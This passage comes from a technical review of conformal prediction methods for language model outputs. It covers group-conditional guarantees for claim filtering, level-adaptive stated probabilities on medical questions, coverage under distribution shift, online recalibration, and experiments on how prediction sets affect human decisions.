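Features can also be numerical, such as the number of people who read about a topic. The guarantee then covers averages weighted toward some values of the feature, but not each value separately. Gibbs and colleagues also allow more flexible functions. Coverage is then no longer exact, but the method can estimate how far off it is. On data about crime in US communities, the method correctly estimated that coverage was too low for older communities and too high for wealthy ones.

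*SpeedCP (2025)* speeds up this kind of flexible fit and uses regions in a numerical representation of the inputs instead of named groups. Its guarantee applies to the regions the system calculates, whether or not they correspond to real topics.

### Methods for overlapping groups in generated text

Jung and colleagues also fit a quantile regression to overlapping groups, but they leave the new case out of the fit. They give a calibration-conditional guarantee, which is a stronger type, but its error term shrinks slowly as data are added. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the coverage of this method was noticeably too low with five to ten features per 100 calibration cases, while Gibbs and colleagues' own method stayed close to its target.

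*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) tested methods for overlapping groups on biographies generated by Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct. Two standard conformal methods met their coverage targets of 50 to 90 percent overall but missed them within subgroups. Versions that took the groups into account reduced the average subgroup error for both models and all three ways of scoring claims.

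Better coverage within groups can make the output less useful. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport (2025)* reports that the method of Gibbs and colleagues produced sets significantly larger than optimal, in part because its guarantee is stronger.

### Biographies of little-known people

Cherian and colleagues apply the conditional method to claim filtering. The score of a calibration response is still the cutoff needed to remove its false claims, but the cutoff for a new response depends on features of that response and its prompt.

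In one experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and each page's views in January 2023 were used as a measure of fame. A language model labeled the claims using Wikipedia passages. Because the available scores were poor at identifying false claims in biographies, a response counted as correct if it kept at most three false claims.

With Mohri and Hashimoto's single cutoff, the error rate varied with the popularity of the page, and filtered biographies were substantially less reliable for people the model had probably seen little text about. The conditional method brought the error rate close to its target at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

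The cutoff was a cubic function of page views, so the theory does not strictly guarantee coverage within each of the five popularity bands that the researchers checked. There is also the least evidence for pages with fewer than 100 views, where the problem is worst. These pages made up 1.5 percent of the biographies, or about 88 of the 5,890 used for calibration.

### Stating a different probability for each answer

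Instead of cutting difficult answers more heavily, a system can keep most of the text and state a lower probability that it is correct. Cherian and colleagues call this level-adaptive conformal prediction. The tolerated error rate becomes a function α(x), which they choose so that most answers keep at least 70 percent of their claims:

1. They run the conditional filter on some of the data at 50 values of α between 0 and 1.
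2. For each answer in another part of the data, they record the smallest α from which at least 70 percent of the claims always survive.
3. They fit a function that predicts the 85th percentile of these values from the features, so that about 85 percent of answers should keep enough claims.
4. They limit α(x) to between 0.1 and 0.5.
5. On separate data, they calibrate the cutoff with α(x) in place of α.

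Suppose an answer needs α = 0.37 to keep enough of its text. The system then filters it lightly and reports a 63 percent probability that no false claim remains. As a design choice, the reported probability cannot fall below 50 percent. If an answer would need α above 0.5, the filter may therefore remove more than 30 percent of its claims.

A stated probability is calibrated if it matches how often such answers are correct, just as it should rain on 70 percent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance. The method can guarantee this for a range of stated probabilities I and a group G:

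P(no false claims | stated probability in I, prompt in G) = average stated probability in I and G.

If 1,000 answers have stated probabilities between 60 and 65 percent, with an average of 62, about 620 of them should contain no false claims.

This works only if the regression includes the stated probability among its features. Without it, the theory guarantees only that the average of all stated probabilities equals the overall rate of correct answers, which would hold even if the system assigned the probabilities at random. In a simulation, the stated and true probabilities were unrelated without this feature but agreed once it was added. For the medical experiment, Cherian and colleagues added a feature for each five-point range of stated probabilities.

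### Learning a score that keeps more claims

The same paper introduces conditional boosting, which learns how to combine several claim scores. It starts with initial weights, calibrates the filter on part of the data, counts the claims the filter keeps in another part, and adjusts the weights to increase that number.

The adjustment requires knowing how a small change in the weights moves the cutoff. A linear quantile regression passes exactly through a few calibration scores, which determine the whole function. As long as it still passes through the scores of the same few cases after the change, the movement of the cutoff is easy to calculate from those scores.

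The learning step uses the conditional filter because a method that only has to meet its coverage target on average can improve its other results by covering hard cases poorly. In a simulation where some outcomes were much more variable than others, an earlier learning method sometimes produced shorter intervals, but its coverage was extremely poor for the most variable outcomes. Conditional boosting kept coverage close to the target for those outcomes too.

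### Results on medical questions

Cherian and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to questions from four medical collections. They combined four scores for each claim: how often it appeared in other responses, its position, the model's stated confidence, and the probability the model gave to the claim being true. They learned the weights and α(x) on some of the questions, then split the rest at random 100 times, each time keeping 500 for testing.

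A fixed 90 percent target removed most of the text even with the learned score, which raised retention from 24 to only 39 percent. With the adaptive level, most answers kept at least 70 percent of their claims, and the stated probabilities ranged from 50 to 85 percent. Within each five-point range, the stated probabilities closely matched the measured share of answers with no unsupported claims.

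One question was how often a person needs a shingles vaccine. The model replied that adults aged 50 and older typically receive two doses, two to six months apart, once in their lifetime, and advised asking a healthcare provider. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed nearly all of this answer at the 90 percent level. The adaptive method kept almost the whole answer and assigned it a probability of 63 percent.

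These probabilities depend on a weak judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both wrote the answers and labeled each claim as supported or unsupported by a reference. A language model also wrote some of the references. In K-QA, for example, physicians had answered only 201 of the 1,077 questions. The stated 63 percent is therefore the probability that GPT-3.5-Turbo would label every remaining claim as supported by such a reference.

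The groups in this experiment were the source collections, so the experiment does not show that the probabilities were accurate for each area of medicine. The other features were the lengths of the prompt and the answer, and the average and spread of the frequency scores.

For biographies, the stated probability was for a looser standard, that the text contained at most three false claims. When Cherian and colleagues allowed no false claims and still wanted to keep most of the text, the stated probability was rarely above 50 percent.

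### Adjusting the filter without group labels

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* aims for even coverage across topics without specifying the topics. Its method converts each prompt into a list of 32 numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. A small neural network uses these numbers to predict τ(x), the cutoff for that kind of prompt. The method divides each claim's score by τ(x) for its prompt, then calibrates a single threshold on separate data.

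Suppose a claim has an uncertainty score of 0.3. If τ(x) is 0.6, the adjusted score is 0.5, but if τ(x) is 0.2, it is 1.5. A threshold of 1 would keep the claim in the first case and delete it in the second. The usual proof still gives marginal coverage, however bad the network's predictions are, because the developer trains the network on separate data. Coverage within a topic is not guaranteed and depends on how well the network predicts.

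The experiments used 300 texts in each of eight categories, and GPT-4o labeled the claims. The table shows the percentage of Mistral 7B's texts that contained no false claims after filtering, when the target was 80%. The last row shows the average distance from the target across all eight categories.

| Category | Single cutoff | Adaptive | Separate cutoffs | Cherian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
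| Inventions | 85.6 | 81.0 | 80.1 | 82.4 |
| Artworks | 75.5 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| Landmarks | 73.3 | 79.0 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Average distance | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Unlike the adaptive method, the last two methods use the category of each prompt. With Gemma 3 12B, the single cutoff did worse, with only 65 percent coverage for artworks, and the adaptive method raised this to 81 percent. At a 95 percent target with Mistral, coverage for landmarks rose from 91 to 95 percent.

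However, the distances in the last row come from coverage averaged over 100 random splits of the same data, which hides the variation between splits. Across splits, the standard deviation of coverage in a single category was about 5 to 6 percentage points with the adaptive method, compared with 3 to 4 with the single cutoff. Some of this variation comes from the small test sets, which had about 90 texts per category. Even so, a developer who calibrates once should not expect coverage in every category to be within one point of the target.

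The adaptive method also did not make the texts more complete. With Mistral, it deleted between 81 and 92 percent of the claims, depending on the category, and about 82 percent of the correct ones. The single cutoff removed about as many. The adaptive method deleted fewer claims in categories like inventions and more in categories like landmarks, but both methods left an average of 3.7 claims in each text. Keeping more text would require better claim scores or a lower target.

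### Who chooses the groups

With the conditional method, the developer decides which groups get a guarantee. A hospital might choose medical specialties, but patients might care more about age, language or how rare their disease is. A group the developer leaves out can still have low coverage. Gibbs and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the field to choose the features and note that laws may protect certain groups.

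Including every available feature can make the results worse. In a simulation with features unrelated to the outcome, prediction sets and coverage errors for individual features both grew as more features were added. If there are more features than calibration cases, the regression can fit any score for the new case exactly, so the method cannot rule out any outcome.

A developer could instead check coverage first and add groups where it is low. Gibbs and colleagues think such small adjustments are probably harmless, but their theory requires choosing the groups before looking at the calibration data. It is safer to use one sample to find groups with low coverage and a fresh one to calibrate.

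Equal coverage also doesn't give every group equally useful answers. If the model knows little about obscure people, their biographies must be shorter to have the same error rate as others. If every biography must instead keep 70 percent of its claims, the biographies of obscure people will contain more errors. Changing the threshold can't remove this difference, because it comes from the model and the claim scores.

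### Whether a stated 63 percent is useful

A reader who sees "63 percent" learns that the answer has a 37 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, but not which one. The number can also be misleading when an answer is long. If an answer has eight claims and their errors are independent, 63 percent for the whole answer corresponds to about 94 percent for each claim. Someone who only wants to know the age at which doctors recommend the vaccine may therefore trust the answer too little, though a reader who plans to follow all of it may reasonably want to check with a doctor.

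The adaptive level gives such a reader more useful text than an almost empty response. But the system set the level at 63 percent to preserve the text, regardless of how harmful a mistake would be. A question about combining two drugs could get the same level as one about vitamins. Cherian and colleagues note that a developer could instead use a stricter α for high-stakes prompts, which would again remove more of the answer.

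An operator could also withhold every answer with a stated probability below a cutoff such as 80 percent. Because the method calibrates each range of stated probabilities separately, at least 80 percent of the remaining answers should contain no unsupported claims. Ordinary abstention does not provide this guarantee, since it limits wrong answers only as a share of all prompts. But stated probabilities in the medical experiment reached only about 85 percent, so this cutoff would leave only answers with stated probabilities between 80 and about 85 percent.

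## What the guarantee promises when prompts change

Separate thresholds can give each topic its own 90 percent coverage, but this still depends on next month's medical questions resembling last month's. All the guarantees so far depend on an assumption of this kind. A 90 percent guarantee means that if a prompt comes at random from the same source as the calibration prompts and goes through the same system, the output meets its target with probability at least 90 percent. Recent methods, such as the posterior sampling of Emmenegger and colleagues, still rely on this assumption.

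As Campos and colleagues point out, the probability in the guarantee refers to a random input, not to the particular one a user has typed. The guarantee therefore does not apply to any one answer or to one user's session. If every session of ten questions contained exactly one wrong answer, the system would meet its 90 percent target even though every user got a wrong answer.

The guarantee does not cover prompts written to cause failure, because they do not come from the calibration source. An attacker who finds one prompt that reliably produces a false claim can send it repeatedly, and the error rate on those prompts is 100 percent.

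### How use departs from calibration

Even without attackers, the prompts a system receives can differ from the calibration prompts in several ways:

- **New topics:** A company launches a product, and customers ask about features that no calibration prompt mentions.
- **New phrasing:** Employees wrote the calibration prompts as full questions, but customers type keywords or paste in error messages.
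- **Conversations:** A follow-up such as "And for children?" depends on earlier turns, including any mistakes the system made in them.
- **Model updates:** The prompts stay the same, but the responses and the mistakes in them change.
- **Selective use:** People answer easy questions themselves and turn to the system only for hard ones.

Selective use can do a lot of damage without any new kind of prompt. The system described earlier, with 95 percent coverage on easy prompts and 70 percent on hard ones, reaches 90 percent overall when 20 percent of prompts are hard. If the hard share grows to 50 percent, coverage becomes

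0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825.

The error rate rises from 10 to 17.5 percent, although the model, the threshold and the coverage within each group have not changed. Separate thresholds for easy and hard prompts would prevent this increase if the system can recognize hard prompts and the new hard prompts resemble those in the calibration set.

### How far coverage can fall

Let P be the distribution of the calibration cases and Q the distribution of the new ones. Their total variation distance d(P, Q), the measure used earlier for label noise, limits how much the probability of any event can change. For a given threshold, "the output misses its target" is one such event, so its probability can rise by at most d(P, Q). If the new case is independent of the calibration set, then

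coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q).

In the example, 30 percent of the probability moves from easy to hard prompts, so the distance is 0.3 and the lower bound on coverage is only 60 percent. Coverage actually falls by 7.5 points, because it differs by only 25 points between the two groups and 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The drop would reach 30 points only if the system covered every easy prompt and no hard ones.

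Coverage depends on a case only through its nonconformity score, so the bound can use the distance between the two distributions of scores. This distance is never larger than the distance between the two distributions of cases, and it can be much smaller. For example, if customers start writing in Spanish and the system handles Spanish just as well, the scores stay the same even though the prompts are completely different. However, computing the scores of new cases requires knowing which of their outputs are correct, and a developer with enough of those labels could recalibrate instead.

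### Giving more weight to the calibration cases that matter

If the developer knows how the mix of prompts has changed, they can correct the threshold without new labels. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight equal to the ratio

w(x) = (probability of x among new prompts) / (probability of x among calibration prompts).

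In the usual proof, each of the n+1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. After a shift, a case that is more typical of the new prompts is more likely to be the new one. For independent cases, the probability is proportional to w. The method therefore replaces the equal shares of 1/(n+1) with

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new prompt. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares of the calibration cases up to that score add up to at least 1−α. The new prompt's own share counts as an infinitely high score, because its real score is unknown.

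In the example, the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for an easy prompt and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a hard one, so a hard calibration case counts four times as much as an easy one. With 80 easy and 20 hard cases, each group contributes half the total weight, which matches the new mix. Weighting gives full marginal coverage under the new distribution, but the threshold varies more from one calibration set to another. A common formula for the effective number of cases, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 64 here instead of 100.

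Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, each with five features. They created a shift by resampling the test cases, set a coverage target of 90 percent, and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits.

| Test cases and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary conformal prediction | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary conformal prediction | 82.2% |
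| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell the calibration inputs from the new ones. If p is the classifier's probability that an input is new, then p/(1−p) is proportional to the ratio. This step needs many prompts but no correctness labels.

### Why the ratio is hard to estimate for text

The wing data had five features, and one of the two classifiers assumed the same type of shift that the researchers had created. Even so, the other, more flexible classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. They expect ratios to be hard to estimate when inputs have many features, as prompts do.

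A classifier can also separate new prompts from calibration prompts too well. If half of the new prompts mention a product that hardly any calibration prompt mentions, the classifier will pick up on its name even if questions about it are no harder than others, and the few calibration prompts that mention it will get most of the weight. Suppose 5 of 1,000 calibration cases have a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 0.1. The effective number of cases is about 7, which is too few for a finite threshold at α = 0.1. A new prompt with a weight of 100 would get an infinite threshold because its own share of the total weight is 14 percent, which is more than α. If no calibration prompt could have mentioned the product, the ratio is undefined and the method does not apply.

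If the shares of different topics have changed but prompts within each topic are like the earlier ones, a prompt's weight is its topic's new share divided by the old one. Tibshirani and colleagues describe this shortcut for a hospital that knows how its patients differ from another hospital's in one characteristic, such as sex. A company can count topics more reliably than it can estimate the probability of a whole prompt, but the counts don't capture changes in how people ask about each topic.

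The method also assumes covariate shift, meaning the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and outcomes does not. For generated text, the outcomes include the model's response and whether it is correct. A model update changes the responses to the same prompts, and an election can make last year's correct answer wrong. Weights based on prompts cannot correct for either change. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe similar weights for label shift, in which the mix of correct labels changes but the inputs for each label do not. These weights could suit a system that sorts emails and starts getting more refund requests, but free-text answers have no fixed list of labels to count.

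### Weights without a known ratio

Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved a more general bound in 2023, which Campos and colleagues give in their survey. The developer chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case, for example a lower one for older cases, and the new case has a weight of 1. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ dᵢ, with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of cases and its distribution after swapping case i with the new case. This distance is zero when the cases are exchangeable. The bound holds for any kind of shift, but the guaranteed coverage falls as the distances grow.

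Suppose 100 old cases have a distance of 0.2 and 99 recent ones have a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, the coverage loss is at most (100 × 0.2 + 99 × 0.02)/200, or about 11 percentage points. If the old cases get a weight of 0.1, it is at most about 3.6 points. Discounting old cases reduces the possible loss but leaves a smaller effective sample. Nobody knows the distances in practice, so a developer can use the bound to justify discounting old cases but not to calculate the coverage of a real system.

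Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, apply this idea to single tokens. Before each token, their system compares the model's internal state with stored states from calibration texts and finds the 100 nearest. It weights their nonconformity scores by closeness and uses the weighted threshold to choose the set of tokens from which the model samples. These weights depend on the data, which violates an assumption of the 2023 proof. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge this and argue from their experiments that the bound is still useful.

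They measured coverage by giving the models a reference text and checking whether each set included its next token. The target was 90 percent.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Coverage | Average set, share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 400 million | 83% | 17% |
| German to English | 1.2 billion | 89% | 25% |
| Japanese to English | 400 million | 85% | 18% |
| Japanese to English | 1.2 billion | 89% | 30% |
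| Web text | 350 million | 94% | 17% |
| Web text | 1.3 billion | 95% | 20% |

The smaller translation model's coverage fell well short of the target, and the researchers could not raise it without making the sets extremely large. The earlier method of Ravfogel and colleagues reached at least 99 percent coverage on all these tasks, but its sets included at least 88 percent of the vocabulary. The nearest-neighbor sets were much smaller but still contained thousands of tokens. Both methods generated text of about the same quality.

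Ulmer and colleagues imitated a shift by adding random noise to the models' internal representations. The nearest-neighbor sets kept coverage close to its previous level, and for web text they grew considerably as the noise increased. Ordinary nucleus sampling lost coverage on web text. The test is convenient because the correct next token stays the same, but random noise may have little in common with a new topic or a new way of asking. The researchers say that the loss of coverage cannot be known in advance and has to be checked for each kind of shift. Like other token-level methods, theirs does not limit errors in a complete answer.

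### Filters calibrated on another model's claims

For complete answers, the best evidence here comes from *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, in which Chen and colleagues deliberately calibrated claim filters on the wrong data. They filtered responses from three small open models using two thresholds, one calibrated on GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had labeled by hand and the other on 50 responses from the open model itself.

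With the GPT-4 claims, the share of fully factual responses often fell below its target, especially at strict targets. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest on math problems. Some scorers based on entailment models seemed to withstand the change in prompts, but they did so by deleting many more true claims, and they lost this advantage when Llama-3.2-3B replaced Qwen3-4B.

People labeled the GPT-4 claims, while GPT-5 nano labeled the others, and the open models had a reference text to work from. Because of these differences, the experiment doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from the change of model alone, but it still shows the risk of calibrating on a public dataset just because its questions look similar.

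In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims in the test responses with false ones, called distractors. GPT-5 nano wrote each distractor by altering a true claim to resemble a mistake a model might make. It then judged whether it could have generated the result itself, and rewrote any distractor that was not convincing enough. The calibration data contained no distractors.

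Factuality fell sharply as the share of distractors grew, and on math problems it dropped rapidly even at 10 percent. Stricter targets recovered some of the loss but also removed many true claims. The test is severe because replacing 10 percent of the claims in a response with ten true ones makes one false, so almost no response of that length is entirely correct before filtering. The test resembles a system whose sources contain convincing misinformation more than a gradual change in users' questions.

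The third experiment also put distractors into the calibration data, while the share in the test responses stayed at 25 percent. With 10 percent in calibration, factuality was still far below the target. With 25 percent it reached the target, and with 50 percent the filter removed more than it needed to. But even when both sets had 25 percent, many more responses ended up empty than when neither set had distractors, especially on math problems.

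This happens because the scorer often rates the distractors as highly as true claims. To remove enough false claims, the threshold has to rise so high that few true claims reach it. Preparing for misinformation in this way also requires a good estimate of how much there will be. If the estimate is too low, factuality falls below its target, and if it is too high, the threshold removes more true claims than necessary.

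### Declining prompts that look unusual

A system can also check each new prompt before it answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, test whether the model is unusually uncertain about a new prompt. Let u be the entropy of the model's answers to the new prompt, which is higher when they vary more, and let uᵢ be the entropy for calibration prompt i. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts with uᵢ ≥ u) / (n+1).

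If 3 of 99 calibration prompts have an entropy at least as high as the new prompt's, the p-value is 0.04, and a system with a cutoff of 0.05 declines to answer. If new prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts, the system declines at most 5 percent of the new ones.

A second version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration prompt only if a prediction set calibrated on the other prompts contains that prompt's correct answer. This can only lower p, so the system declines at least as many prompts as with the first version. Wang and colleagues present both versions as valid p-values, but the second can decline too many exchangeable prompts. If the sets miss the correct answer for half of the most uncertain calibration prompts, the system declines about 10 percent of exchangeable prompts at a cutoff of 0.05.

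The experiments used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a target error rate of 28 percent (α = 0.28). When the threshold was set using psychology questions, the prediction sets missed the correct answer to 83 percent of math questions. Many sets for other subjects were empty because the threshold was too strict for questions on which the model was less confident. After the first version of the test removed unusual prompts, the error rate in math fell to 15 percent. SConU-Pro kept the error rate within the target for every pair of calibration and test subjects.

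These error rates cover only the questions the system accepted. Before the test, 17 percent of the math questions had a set that contained the correct answer. If the sets did not change, the system could reach an error rate of 15 percent only by accepting at most 20 percent of the questions (0.17/0.85 = 0.20). This estimate is rough because Wang and colleagues may have used different nonconformity scores for the two results, but it suggests that the system met its target in math mainly by declining to answer.

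Wang and colleagues' results within a single subject are less convincing. With Qwen-2-7B-Instruct on health questions, for example, the error rate averaged 10.2 percent over 100 splits, with a target of 10, and the test reduced it to 9.4. The excess of 0.2 points is probably chance. Wang and colleagues attribute such excesses to violations of exchangeability, but they split each subject's questions at random, which makes the two halves exchangeable.

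The test can also miss changes, because it detects only prompts on which the model is unusually uncertain. If a product's price has changed and the model gives the old one with high confidence, the entropy is low and the prompt passes. A large p-value is therefore not evidence that the guarantee applies to a prompt. Even when prompts are exchangeable, the ordinary proof covers all prompts together and not the accepted ones separately, although the accepted prompts are usually easier.

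### Adjusting α after each error

Online methods don't try to model the shift. They change the threshold whenever the system turns out to be right or wrong. Gibbs and Candès proposed such a method in 2021, one of several for non-exchangeable data that Campos and colleagues mention. The system keeps a working error rate αₜ, uses it to set the threshold for prompt t, and then updates it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

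Here errₜ is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, an error lowers αₜ by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when 10 percent of outputs are wrong.

For a claim filter that returns an empty answer whenever αₜ is zero or below, the number of errors after T prompts is at most

αT + (α₁ + γ)/γ.

An empty answer is never wrong, so αₜ cannot fall further once it reaches zero and always stays above −γ. If α₁ is also 0.1, the system makes at most 103 errors in 1,000 prompts. This bound requires no assumption about where the prompts come from, so it holds even if an attacker writes them.

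The limit applies to total errors over time, and the system may have to return many empty answers to stay within it. Three errors in a row at the start lower αₜ to −0.035, so at least the next eight answers are empty. Methods that return a set of sampled answers can't avoid errors this way, because an empty set counts as a miss. The sampling floor therefore still limits them, however low αₜ goes.

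The main difficulty is that the system has to learn whether each answer was correct, ideally before it handles the next prompt, and nobody checks most answers from a chatbot. If users report only half of the errors and the system counts every unreported answer as correct, it will settle at a reported error rate of 10 percent and a true one of about 20 percent. Users are also least likely to report a false answer when it is convincing. An automatic judge can check every answer, but the limit then applies to the errors the judge finds.

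### Noticing a shift and recalibrating

A developer who doesn't get feedback on every answer can have people label a random sample of recent outputs. Suppose they check 100 and raise an alarm if at least 16 are wrong. If the true error rate is still 10 percent, the probability of a false alarm is about 4 percent. If it has risen to 17.5 percent, as in the example with more hard prompts, the check detects the change about 70 percent of the time.

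A developer who repeats this check every week for a year has an 88 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The betting approach described earlier for choosing thresholds avoids this problem if the developer bets on errors instead of against them. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.9 after each error and by 0.9 after each correct output. As long as the error rate stays at or below 10 percent, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, no matter how often the developer looks. If the error rate is 17.5 percent, the stake reaches 20 after about 130 labeled outputs on average.

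An alarm may mean that the prompts have changed, but an unlucky calibration set can also push the error rate above its target. In both cases, the remedy is to recalibrate on a fresh set of labeled prompts. This set can include the outputs from the check if the developer drew them at random and kept the information needed to compute their scores. Filtered text alone is not enough, because calibration also needs labels for the claims that the filter removed.

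Comparing the uncertainty scores of old and new prompts requires no labels and can give an earlier warning. However, it can also flag harmless changes in wording and miss a model update that makes wrong answers more confident. For planned changes, such as a new model or a product launch, the developer can label new cases before the release and use a stricter α until they have enough.

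## Whether prediction sets help people decide

Prediction sets can achieve their target coverage and still be of little use, because someone who receives three candidate answers usually has to act on one. Most evidence on how well people choose from such sets comes from experiments with short lists of labels.

### Conformal sets against a fixed three labels

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a pre-registered randomized trial, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited 450 people online and gave each person one of three tasks: naming an everyday object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence, for example as a politician or a sports team. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw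 the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal set.

Participants did 20 practice cases and then 50 or 100 test cases, with a bonus for correct answers. They could choose any label, even one outside the set. The screen showed the set's coverage but not which label the model ranked first.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the correct label was not among the top three on calibration data, and used that rate as α for the conformal sets. Both kinds of set therefore had the same target coverage, but the conformal sets could be shorter on easy cases. The table gives differences in accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation among people.

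| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Coverage: three labels, conformal | 95.0%, 94.1% | 94.4%, 91.8% | 98.3%, 98.2% |
| Average conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Three labels against no help | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Conformal against no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conformal against three labels | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed sets on every task. If scores are roughly normal, an effect size (d) of 0.5 means a randomly chosen person with conformal sets outscores a randomly chosen person with fixed sets about 64 percent of the time. The smallest of the three effects was on the emotion task, where average accuracy was 59.1 percent with conformal sets and 55.4 percent with fixed sets.

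The sets did not reliably save time. People with conformal sets were clearly faster only on the names task (d = 0.9 compared with each of the other two groups), and people without help were fastest on the emotions task.

The conformal sets were smaller on average than the fixed ones, and their size varied with the model's uncertainty. The trial cannot separate the effects of these two differences. In a follow-up on emotions, Cresswell and colleagues used a less well-tuned score, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels and lowered accuracy to 56.9 percent. People did about as well as before on sets of any given size, but they saw fewer single-label sets, where accuracy was highest.

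Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from cases where the model gives only one label, and showing people its top label would have the same effect in those cases. The trial had no group that saw only the top label. Such a group might have done well, because the model's top label was right 67.2 percent of the time on emotions, more often than people with conformal sets were. The model alone also did better than assisted people on names, but not on objects.

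### A thousand labels and damaged images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included that missing comparison. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. They saw either no prediction, the model's top label with its probability, the top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set with a 95 percent coverage target and no probabilities. Everyone could search the full list for another label.

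Only four of the 16 images resembled the calibration images. The other 12 had heavy blur, snow or frost added, so the coverage guarantee no longer applied to them. Overall accuracy was 66 percent with conformal sets, 64 percent with the top ten, 63 percent with the top label and 41 percent without predictions. These similar averages hide larger differences between kinds of image:

| Images | Average set | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
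|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged, hard, smaller sets | 8.0 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Damaged, easy | 5.0 or 28.1 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Damaged, hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Damaged, hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy damaged images, all three displays always contained the correct label, yet people with conformal sets did 10 points worse than people who saw only the top label. The extra wrong labels, or the lack of probabilities, evidently lowered accuracy. On hard undamaged images, the advantage of the smaller sets is uncertain because the estimates' intervals overlap. Accuracy on these images was only 52.8 percent with sets averaging 51.5 labels.

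On the hard damaged images, conformal sets helped because they still contained the correct label 90 percent of the time, while the top ten labels did so at most 60 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues mention that coverage was nearer 80 percent in other selections of damaged images, so this test favored conformal sets. Even so, people shown the largest sets did no better than people shown no prediction, who got 52.2 percent of those images right.

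Participants misjudged how much the displays were worth. Those who saw conformal sets earned about a dollar more in bonuses than those who saw no predictions, but said they would pay $1.78 on average for the same help again. The other two groups gave similar amounts.

### Making people choose from the set

Participants in both trials were free to reject the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether this freedom helps. In the study, 2,751 people made 194,407 predictions about images with 16 possible labels. A strict version of the system accepted only labels from the set, while a lenient version encouraged people to use the set but let them choose a label outside it. People were more accurate with the strict version.

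Leaving the set helps only when the set is wrong and the person knows better, and people apparently could not tell well enough when that was. Under the strict version, accuracy is

P(set contains the correct label) × P(person picks it | set contains it).

Suppose that at 95 percent coverage people pick the correct label 80 percent of the time when the set contains it, so their accuracy is 76 percent. If 90 percent coverage gives smaller sets, and people pick the correct label 88 percent of the time when it is included, accuracy rises to about 79 percent. The larger α is then more useful than the more cautious one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez search for the most useful α by observing people's choices, assuming that removing wrong labels from a set never leads someone who would have chosen correctly to choose wrongly.

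A strict system can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count a case as harmed if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Under the same assumption, this happens exactly when the person would have been right alone and the set lacks the correct label. If the sets miss the correct label in 10 of 100 cases, and people alone would have got 4 of those 10 right, the system harms 4 cases. If it also corrects wrong answers in 12 others, average accuracy rises by 8 percentage points, but a patient whose case is among the 4 harmed is still worse off.

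A developer can estimate this harm from people's unaided answers, before anyone uses the system, and limit it with conformal risk control. Straitouri and colleagues applied the method to data from two studies with people and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. No experiment can fully verify the assumption behind the estimate, because it concerns what the same person would do in two different situations.

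### Equal coverage, unequal help

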